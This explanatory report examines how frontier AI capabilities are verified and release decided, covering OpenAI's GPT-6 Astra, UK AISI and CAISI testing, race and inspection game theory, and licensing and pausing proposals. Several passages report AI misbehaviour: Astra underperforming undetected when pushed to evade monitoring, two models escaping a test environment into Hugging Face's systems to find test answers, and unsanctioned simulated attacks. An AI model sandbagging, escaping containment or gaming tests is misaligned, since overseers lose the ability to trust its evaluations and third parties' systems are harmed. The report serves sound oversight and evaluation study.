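# Who verifies AI capabilities and decides which may be deployed

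## What it takes to verify a capability and decide on its release

Verifying an AI capability means establishing what a model can or cannot do, with evidence that people outside the developer can check. Deciding on deployment means settling who, if anyone, may use the model and on what terms. As of December 2026, this work is divided among the companies that build the models, a few government testing institutes, outside evaluators, state and European Union law, and a US review process whose rules the government has not published. No body does it for all rival companies and countries. A coordination layer would fill that gap with institutions and technical means that let competing developers and states check each other's models and decide which may be deployed.

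In early August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its GPT-6 Astra model had critical hacking abilities, and it slowed development while it tested further, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did reach the level the company calls Critical, which means roughly that it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks with nobody guiding each step. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards, the measures that keep people from misusing a model and keep the model from acting outside set limits, were good enough for release, and it began selling Astra two days later.

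Others then have to decide whether to believe this. A rival such as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sees the announcement and later the public product, but not the version with the safeguards off. It also has its own launches to time. A regulator wants the answer before launch, while the developer can still make changes. A foreign government has networks that an attacker might target, but it may have no authority over OpenAI. Britain's testing body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), did examine Astra before release, as TNW noted in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

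OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date because, in the company's tests, it kept to explicit security restrictions far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 9 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has included a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. On 28 September, UK AISI published simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests differed, so neither result refutes the other, but no body is responsible for reconciling them.

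### Four separate tasks

People often use "verification" for four different tasks: establishing what a model can do, judging whether that is acceptable, enforcing the judgement, and making sure that rivals are subject to the same rule.

Evaluators establish what a model can do through evaluations, which are structured tests of ability or behaviour. This takes more work than a score suggests. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. Irregular, an outside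 testing firm, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra's success rate on its hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for the predecessor, and that neither model solved any of its elite challenges.

A success would have proved the capability claim, but that last zero shows only that the model failed with those tools, those prompts and that budget. Results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. UK AISI has shown that raising the cap on the computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability, and even how fast the frontier appears to advance. A model may also underperform on purpose, and Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

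Even if everyone accepts the measurements, someone still has to decide whether the results are acceptable, and more testing will not settle that. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters back up the refusals. Whether that is enough depends on what harm the remaining requests could do, and to whom. OpenAI applied the standard in its own safety framework, its published rules on which test results require which safeguards. A country with poorly defended hospitals could decide from the same figures that the model should not be released there.

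The enforcement OpenAI describes is self-imposed. It paused some training for two weeks after a security incident in July, held certain larger runs back for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August once its new requirements were in place. This restraint was real and presumably cost money, but it lasts only as long as the company wants it to. To stop an unwilling developer, an outsider needs legal power or control over something the developer cannot do without. UK AISI has neither, and its testing is voluntary. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the responsible minister defended that arrangement in August but declined to rule out a law.

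When a developer waits for a test that its competitor skips, only that developer's release is delayed. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same week as Astra, and UK AISI had not received it beforehand. According to TNW, the Financial Times reported that this was a first for a major model and that comparable US organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation at the time, and this may have been a single decision rather than a policy.

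AI capabilities are already being tested, but nobody has connected the separate efforts. Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to pre-deployment testing by UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Fathom's *The Missing Layer* describes a similar gap among ordinary businesses that use AI, where assurance work exists but is "not shared, not interoperable, and not recognized" by those who need to rely on it. Fathom is an advocacy group and its examples are hospitals and payroll firms, but the problem is probably worse between competitors, who have better reasons to distrust each other's tests.

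Part of the link between verifying a capability and deciding on its release might be technical. In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, the research group Forethought imagines AI intermediaries that could read each side's secrets to check whether it is keeping a deal, without being able to pass those secrets to the other side. Forethought acknowledges that an automated arbiter would need a degree of fairness and neutrality that nobody can attain today, and that the same tools could help AI companies collude against everyone else.

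### What a developer releases, and to whom

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable existing models. It is stored as a file of weights, the numbers set during training. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to set them, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Rules can apply above a compute threshold, which is a FLOP count, or a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt, such as OpenAI's Critical level. A compute threshold is easy to apply because the developer knows the FLOP count before anyone tests the model, but the count is only a rough guide to danger. A capability threshold is based on the danger itself, but its reliability depends on the quality of the testing.

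A model's weights do nothing until someone runs them, so the decision to release them depends on who will run them. A full argument that a system is safe is usually called a safety case. UK AISI defines it as an argument about "a particular training or deployment context", so the same weights can pass in one context and fail in another.

A model can cause harm while only its developer is using it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A check made only before public release would have come too late for the unreleased model. OpenAI's framework accordingly requires safeguards for Astra's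 internal use too, and the company restricted the model's use for a period before making it more widely available to its own staff as a coding agent.

When access to a model is restricted, much of the release decision depends on who will use it, so whoever approves the release has to vet people and organisations as well as the model. Ticong (2026) explains in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available, while Mythos lets vetted researchers do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. OpenAI likewise opened Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first.

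Safe public access depends almost entirely on the safeguards, since some users will try to defeat them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how much capability those safeguards hold back. With cyber safeguards disabled, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The institute notes that this result, which measures capability, does not reflect how the public versions perform. The developer also keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can quickly tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model.

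Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it, and filters that run on the developer's servers are not included in the download. Protections built into the weights may not last either. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning, which is further training by anyone who has the weights. The decision to release the weights therefore has to account for every later user in advance.

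Open-weight models also limit how long other companies can keep a dangerous ability restricted. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI warns that these measurements do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability. If they do, a company that limits a dangerous ability to vetted users will delay its spread only by months.

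### Why rivals cannot settle it between themselves

In this example, two developers can each slow down until safeguards are ready or race ahead. Each outcome has a score for each developer, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each cell lists developer A's score first and developer B's second.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A and B each choose whether to race or slow down, and a higher score is better. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they both race and get 2 when they could both have had 3. Promising to slow down does not help, because each gains by breaking the promise. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Experts gave Nolan a similar reason for the petition of July 2026, in which more than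 1,200 AI workers asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. They said that a company that slows down alone falls behind less cautious rivals.

The scores are made up, though, and their order is assumed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that share the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk appears only when capabilities run ahead of safety research, and in the simplest version it is then a constant λ per unit of time. Let s be the speed of safety progress as a share of top development speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − s)(α − β). Joint restraint is worth more than a joint race once λ is at least that large.

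Firms can sustain restraint only above that line. Racing can also sustain itself there, until the risk is high enough that racing stops being an equilibrium. In the table, enough shared danger lowers the 4 below the 3, without any government action. This is a serious qualification, but it holds only if firms believe the risk is that high and, at middling levels of risk, can also see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model internally and deploying it. A firm can then accelerate unseen and hold a lasting lead by the time its rival finds out, so restraint survives at those middling levels only if the delay is short.

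### What inspection changes

Inspection works on the temptation to cheat. Consider a developer that has agreed to slow down and whose rival is keeping the agreement. Compared with complying, cheating gains it g if nobody notices and costs it L if somebody does. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × g − p × L

and complying pays once that is zero or less, which means once p ≥ g/(g + L).

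In the table, g is 1, the step from 3 to 4. If the only penalty is that the rival starts racing too, the cheater drops from 3 to 2, so L is 1 and detection has to be 50% likely. If a fine or a ban takes the cheater from 3 to 0 instead, L is 3 and the required chance falls to 25%. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same ordering of outcomes for two countries, with a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 1.5, and gets a required chance of about 32%.

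The reasoning about inspection predates its application to AI. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a classical problem by Dresher, in which an inspector can make fewer visits than there are periods when the inspected party could cheat. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds a chance of detection to a model of an AI race, in which a team whose unsafe work is detected earns nothing from its product in that round.

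The calculation assumes that the rival complies. A developer that suspects its rival is already cheating is choosing between 1 and 2, so the formula no longer describes its choice. In Gan's model, too, both sides could still race even with the monitoring.

It also assumes that an inspector can recognise a breach, but evaluations are too weak to guarantee this. The p in the formula is the chance that someone inspects multiplied by the chance that the inspection reveals the breach. If tests miss half of all breaches, inspecting every model once gives a p of 50%, which is just enough to deter cheating when L is 1. If they miss more than half, one inspection per model cannot deter cheating at that penalty, so either the tests have to improve or the penalty has to grow.

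Even when the probability of detection, p, reaches Gan's threshold for deterrence, a country that cheats anyway succeeds about 68% of the time. That is a poor margin if the country gets a model that can break into hardened networks. Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. Monitoring costs money too, and in Gan's model both countries sign only if it costs each of them no more than they gain from cooperation.

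Any arrangement for governing these models has to specify who tests them, who decides whether to release them, what happens when release is refused, and whom the rules apply to. Under OpenAI's own framework, OpenAI tests its models with some outside help and decides whether to release them. If it decides against a release, it waits. The framework applies to no other company.

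## Proposals for licensing and coordinated pausing, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on catastrophic risks from technology, called on all AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no lab paused. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that none of them could be confident the others would follow. The letter provided no inspector to check whether labs had paused and no penalty for those that hadn't. Over the following months, several groups of researchers, some of them employed by the labs, proposed arrangements with both.

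### A licence before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed building regulation in layers. Developers, academics and safety specialists would first agree on standards for testing and release. Developers would then register large projects with a regulator and report on them, while audits and whistleblower protections would help the regulator catch what the reports left out. Finally, a supervisory authority could respond to breaches by publishing them, fining the company or barring it from the market. Licensing acts earlier, by requiring the government's consent before a developer can release a model widely.

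A licence for development was also considered, because a model can be stolen or used before its public release. Staff and crowdworkers use it before the public does, and a company may keep a model to itself and sell only what it produces. US law already has similar requirements in other fields. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

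Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for activities where the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified. They also quote a blunter remark by Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND: "I think we need a licensing regime."

What a developer could do with a finished model would depend on its risk assessment. They sketched four outcomes:

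| Finding | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | No extra limits on release | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on passing the weights to high-risk parties | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights |
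| Severe risks alongside safe uses | Release with safeguards, such as identity checks on users | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | No release, protection against theft, possibly deletion | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

GPT-6 Astra belongs in one of the last two rows, depending on how much one trusts its safeguards. Under a licence, a regulator would make that judgement instead of OpenAI, probably from much the same refusal rates, and the judgement would be no easier.

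*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a possible application process based on the US Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for new aircraft types. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first apply for permission to train, submitting a timeline, a forecast of the model's abilities and proof of security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to meet each one. The regulator would approve the release only after checking the results. The approval would state the conditions of use and the safety work that had to continue afterwards.

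Both schemes would use a compute threshold to decide which models to cover, and Anderljung and colleagues gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example. But better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2023 would take about 10²⁴ by mid-2027, and a fixed threshold would miss it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by formula as models improve. They also noted that someone could download an open model just below the threshold and train it further.

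### Private regulators that companies must hire

A licensing agency needs engineers who can keep up with the labs. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark (of Anthropic) doubt that governments can recruit enough of them or give them the means to invent new testing methods. They instead propose an industry of private regulators, an idea they first set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would decide what outcome it wants, license several firms that can show they achieve it, and require every AI developer to hire one. Developers could choose and switch between firms, so the firms would compete on cost and convenience. A firm that misses the government's target could lose its licence, which is meant to stop firms from competing on leniency.

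Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. In their scenario, the government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group licenses applicants that can give high confidence that a model does not help non-state actors make dangerous toxins, even when users try hard to defeat its safeguards. The group keeps re-examining the licence holders and tightens the requirement as the science improves.

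The same private regulator could hold licences in many countries, so a developer could satisfy several governments through one contract. The US and China would not have to agree on technical standards, since each could license only the regulators that met its own goals. That makes the scheme easier to start, but it would not hold Chinese and American developers to the same limit, and a country that set a lower target would let its companies go faster.

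The market for private regulators may be too small at the frontier. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers of a given kind of AI could not support a competitive market of regulators, and the frontier has few developers. A private regulator with only a handful of possible customers has a strong reason to keep them happy. Credit rating agencies show the risk. They had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors, and they failed in the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis. Private regulators therefore still need a competent government to oversee them. Overseeing perhaps five or ten regulators could be less work than overseeing a thousand companies, but it saves little at the frontier, where there are few companies to oversee. US bills have since taken up the idea of private verifiers nevertheless.

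### Certifying countries

A national licence does not reach foreign rivals. Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of international body that might:

- A commission modelled on the UN's climate panel would build scientific consensus on risks. It would have little research to draw on, and governments might politicise it.
- A governance organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Such standards usually take a long time to agree, and states would need a reason to join.
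- A collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. It could end up spreading dangerous abilities as well.
- A joint safety project, like the physics laboratory CERN, would pool researchers and computing power. The labs might not give it enough access to their models, and it could draw safety researchers away from them.

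Only the governance organisation would have any say over what a rival may do. The other three could help it, for example if access to the collaborative's models depended on accepting inspections. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the inspections would be hard to negotiate, because states worry that others will cheat and that inspectors will steal secrets. Attempts to agree on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention failed.

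*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than inspect companies. The organization would set minimum standards and audit whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies and see their confidential information. Each country would license frontier models trained with more than a set amount of compute (for example, 10²⁴ FLOP), the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to refuse unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model.

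As a sanction, certified countries would refuse products that contain AI from uncertified countries and could also stop selling them chips. This would raise L in the inspection formula, the loss from being caught cheating. Trager and colleagues would also make these trade rules a condition of certification. Normally, states must act together to punish a violator, and each would rather leave it to the others. Under this condition, punishment would be automatic unless the states acted together to avoid it.

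Civil aviation already works roughly this way. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, audits national oversight systems, and the FAA can bar a country's airlines from the US if that country falls short. Such a ban is enforceable because aircraft have to land, but customs officers cannot stop an AI model at the border in the same way. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to change to deal with software. They also warn that if one large market left, many other countries could follow. Their proposal excludes military AI, so a government could escape the rules by bringing a project under its armed forces.

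### Test, pause, notify

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett addressed the rivals directly in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out their scheme in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
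3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach set safety thresholds.

The third step changes the incentives. In the earlier table of outcomes, a developer that stops alone gets 1 while its rival gets 4, and if both keep racing, each gets 2. A developer that would have to stop alone therefore does better by hiding a failed test. If reporting the failure stops the rival too, both get 3, so the developer does better by reporting it. However, the rival then knows that its competitor has stopped and can get 4 by secretly continuing. Much also depends on who decides whether a model is "similar" to the one that failed, because a rival will naturally say that its own is different.

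Alaga and Schuett described four versions of coordinated pausing, with increasingly firm commitments. In the least firm, voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and stop only under public pressure. OpenAI made a related promise in its charter, that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to human-level general AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. Felstead pointed out that the charter does not define such a project or what counts as close.

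Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with each other in which they agree to hire a third party to run the tests, to tell the other signatories about failures, and to pause. In the mutual-auditor version, each developer instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests all the developers' frontier models and tells all of them when to pause. In the last version, the law requires the pause. This would also remove the risk that a joint pause breaks antitrust law, which is serious for a direct agreement between developers.

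A mutual auditor is the best of the three private versions, because no company has to report its own failure or trust a competitor's report. But an auditor who tests models can miss an undeclared training run. The data-centre reports that Trager and colleagues propose would help detect such runs, and a contract between AI companies could not easily replace them.

Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% said a lab should pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The difficulty was making sure that other labs paused too.

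### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear material

These proposals borrow heavily from older systems of control, which differ in what they inspect and in who has to prove what.

| | US drug approval | US aircraft certification | International nuclear inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What officials examine** | Evidence from trials of a particular drug, and the factories that make it | A design, and tests of it against a list of requirements | Stocks and movements of nuclear material |
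| **Who has to prove the case** | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The state declares its material, and inspectors look for discrepancies |
| **Time** | 60 days to refuse a drug under the 1938 law, 180 days from 1962 | An application for a large airliner stays valid for five years | Inspectors aim to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month |

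Drug approval shows how the burden of proof can shift to manufacturers. In 1937 an American company sold a new liquid medicine that it had tested for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. Congress then required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. It added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. *Certified Safe* compares AI to the drug industry before 1938, when any testing before sale was voluntary.

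The evidence is harder to produce for AI than for drugs. A drug has a dose and an intended use, but Hadfield and Clark stress that the developers of a general model cannot anticipate everything people will do with it. A model, unlike a drug, can also change its behaviour because it is being tested. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so if a regulator took 180 days to review a closed model, anyone might already be able to download a model with the same hacking ability by the time it ruled.

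Aircraft certification is the closest fit to a long development project because officials are involved from the design stage. *Certified Safe*, a plan from June 2026, again borrows from aviation, citing two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines were flying an aircraft the FAA had certified. Hadfield and Clark blame underfunded and inadequate oversight, which government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes. Even a well-structured approval system can fail if the regulator relies too much on the manufacturer.

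The technical comparison with engines is also limited. Engineers understand how an engine turns burning fuel into motion and can list the conditions for it to be safe, but nobody has such a list for a frontier model. *Certified Safe* counts the list of requirements and reliable experiments to test them among the main unsolved problems. Developers also keep changing a model after release, and new tools or prompts can reveal abilities that the original tests missed.

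Nuclear inspection differs from the other two because the inspectors do not approve anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states declare and can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the great powers may disagree about what to do. These checks are possible partly because nuclear material is physical and scarce. AI models are files that can easily be copied, so the nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip. Trager and colleagues would therefore license data centres and have an international body track the hardware.

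The bigger difference between nuclear and AI oversight may be political. The nuclear powers agree that other countries should not get nuclear weapons, while the leading AI states are competing with each other and would suspect each other's inspectors of spying. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets.

### Objections and replies

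Licensing could protect the companies it is meant to control, because large developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and the regulator depends on them for expertise. This concern was stronger because *Frontier AI Regulation* had co-authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In the paper, Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents. They proposed subsidies for smaller developers, waiting periods before officials could go to work for companies they had regulated, and a larger role for academics and civil society. These measures would help with conflicts of interest, but the regulator would still need its own testers to learn independently how the newest models work.

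The harm to open development is harder to avoid through better design. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly, which is impossible once its weights are public, so they advise against publishing weights until doing so appears sufficiently safe. They argue that most models would fall below the compute threshold and that small companies would benefit from safer base models to build on. This addresses the concern about ordinary start-ups but does not help developers who want to publish a frontier model's weights, because preventing that is part of the proposal's purpose.

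Some opponents feared that rules would let China take the lead. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2021 that "China's not busy... stopping things because of regulation". Hadfield and Clark answer that China had begun regulating early. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and a later technical standard required models to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. By January 2024, Schmidt had come to support a market in AI testing companies.

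One complaint about licensing was that there were no agreed tests to attach to a licence. China's standard shows that a government can set a pass mark quickly if it is content to count refusals. Measuring whether a model could help build a weapon is much harder, and in 2023 Anderljung and colleagues described the available methods as immature. They recommended investing in tests and standards first and introducing strict enforcement later. That was reasonable advice, but it meant delaying licensing until the tests were better, while the models kept improving.

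### What the United States adopted

The US government began by securing voluntary commitments from AI companies. In July 2023 seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. The companies chose the tests and decided what to do about the results. A company that broke its promise risked bad publicity but faced no specific penalty.

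President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful general models to tell the Commerce Department how those models performed in red-team tests. It also directed NIST, the government's standards institute, to write guidance on how to run the tests. These requirements were close to the registration and reporting that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed, and the order used their example of 10²⁶ FLOP as its main threshold. But developers did not need the government's consent to release a model, whatever the tests showed. According to *Certified Safe*, no model had passed the threshold by August 2024, so the reporting duty did not yet apply to any of them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

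## How capabilities are tested before release, and what the tests can show

While the US government asked only for reports, AI companies were starting to make their own releases depend on test results. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised governments that each would write one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they chose themselves. Britain and the United States meanwhile set up institutes to test the companies' models, but gave the institutes no say over release.

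### From threshold to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework is worth following in full because Astra reached the top of its scale. In the version of April 2025, a decision goes through five steps:

1. The framework sets thresholds for three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up its own development. Each has a High and a Critical level. Besides finding and exploiting unknown flaws, a model can reach Critical for hacking, as OpenAI restated when it first warned about Astra, by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when it has only a general goal.
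2. Staff run automated tests. If these suggest that a model is near a threshold, slower work follows, such as attacks by human experts. The results go into a capabilities report.
3. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Staff argue in a second report that the safeguards are adequate.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee inside the company, reads both reports and makes a recommendation.
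5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may reject the recommendation. The board can reverse it.

So the person who can overrule the safety committee is also responsible for the company's revenue. The check on that person became somewhat stronger when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent could halt a release even where the framework would permit it, though nobody outside OpenAI and its parent has a vote.

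The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even so, OpenAI's promise to slow down weakens if a rival doesn't slow down, which is the problem the prisoner's dilemma describes.

The framework that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's test results for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic publishes that assessment in regular risk reports, and has to explain how any significantly more capable model changes it. The change had a good reason, since Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the concrete tests. But an outsider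 can check whether a score exceeds a limit much more easily than whether an overall judgement is sound. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) on eight claims, several of which call a danger only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". It also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

### Institutes that test but cannot refuse

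The British government founded what is now UK AISI in 2023, and the institute published its first tests of leading models in May 2024. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Its American counterpart, now called CAISI, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

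On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and officials from other agencies can take part, in classified settings if necessary. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

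Developers do not have to act on CAISI's test results. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", but if CAISI finds a model dangerous, the company can disagree and release it anyway. CAISI is also meant to be the industry's main point of contact in government and to inform officials about international competition in AI, so it depends on good relations with the companies it tests. The classified benchmark that the federal government uses to select models for its own review is separate.

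### Inside a government test

UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) describes such a test in unusual detail. The institute had built a simulated company network, or cyber range, called Zero Energy. It wanted to find out whether a model could discover and use a way into a carefully designed network where nobody had deliberately left one.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had the model before its launch and tested it for four days, from 10 to 13 November. The model's cyber safeguards were off; with them on, a refusal would have shown the effect of the filters rather than the model's ability. But an institute that holds models without safeguards needs good security. AISI has published a report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's routine cyber tests,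 and in October it announced security changes while acknowledging that work remained.

The imaginary company does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its network as having separate sections for corporate work, management and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection against malicious software. SpecterOps, a security firm, helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Each model started on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no login for it. AISI gave the model only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section.

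The elicitation was fairly light, and AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could each improve the results. Even so, the models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools as well as running familiar ones. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

AISI then repeated the test, because one success could have been luck. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra broke in on 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours add up to more than a week, so AISI must have run several at once to finish in four days.

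Several conditions made the attack easier than AISI had intended, or easier than it would be in a well-run company:

- A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. They started, in effect, like an attacker who already had a foothold.
- No human or AI defenders watched the network and responded, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection.
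- AISI had to switch off one of Windows' built-in protections, which did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The effects of other conditions are harder to judge. The network is small and has no cloud services or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI wants readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

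The next version of the range will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start from an existing foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

AISI published its report on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. It concluded that the results support the Critical rating, because both Astra models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. OpenAI and AISI agreed, so this case is weak evidence of what would happen if they disagreed. OpenAI could have rejected the findings without breaking any publicly known agreement. A rival or foreign government that wanted AISI's evidence before the launch would have had to get it privately.

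### From April to December

Eight months earlier, AISI had reported the first successful attack on a much weaker network, The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

| | The Last Ones (reported April 2026) | Zero Energy (reported December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, with an expert security review |
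| **Way in** | A 32-step attack that the designers built in | None that the designers built in |
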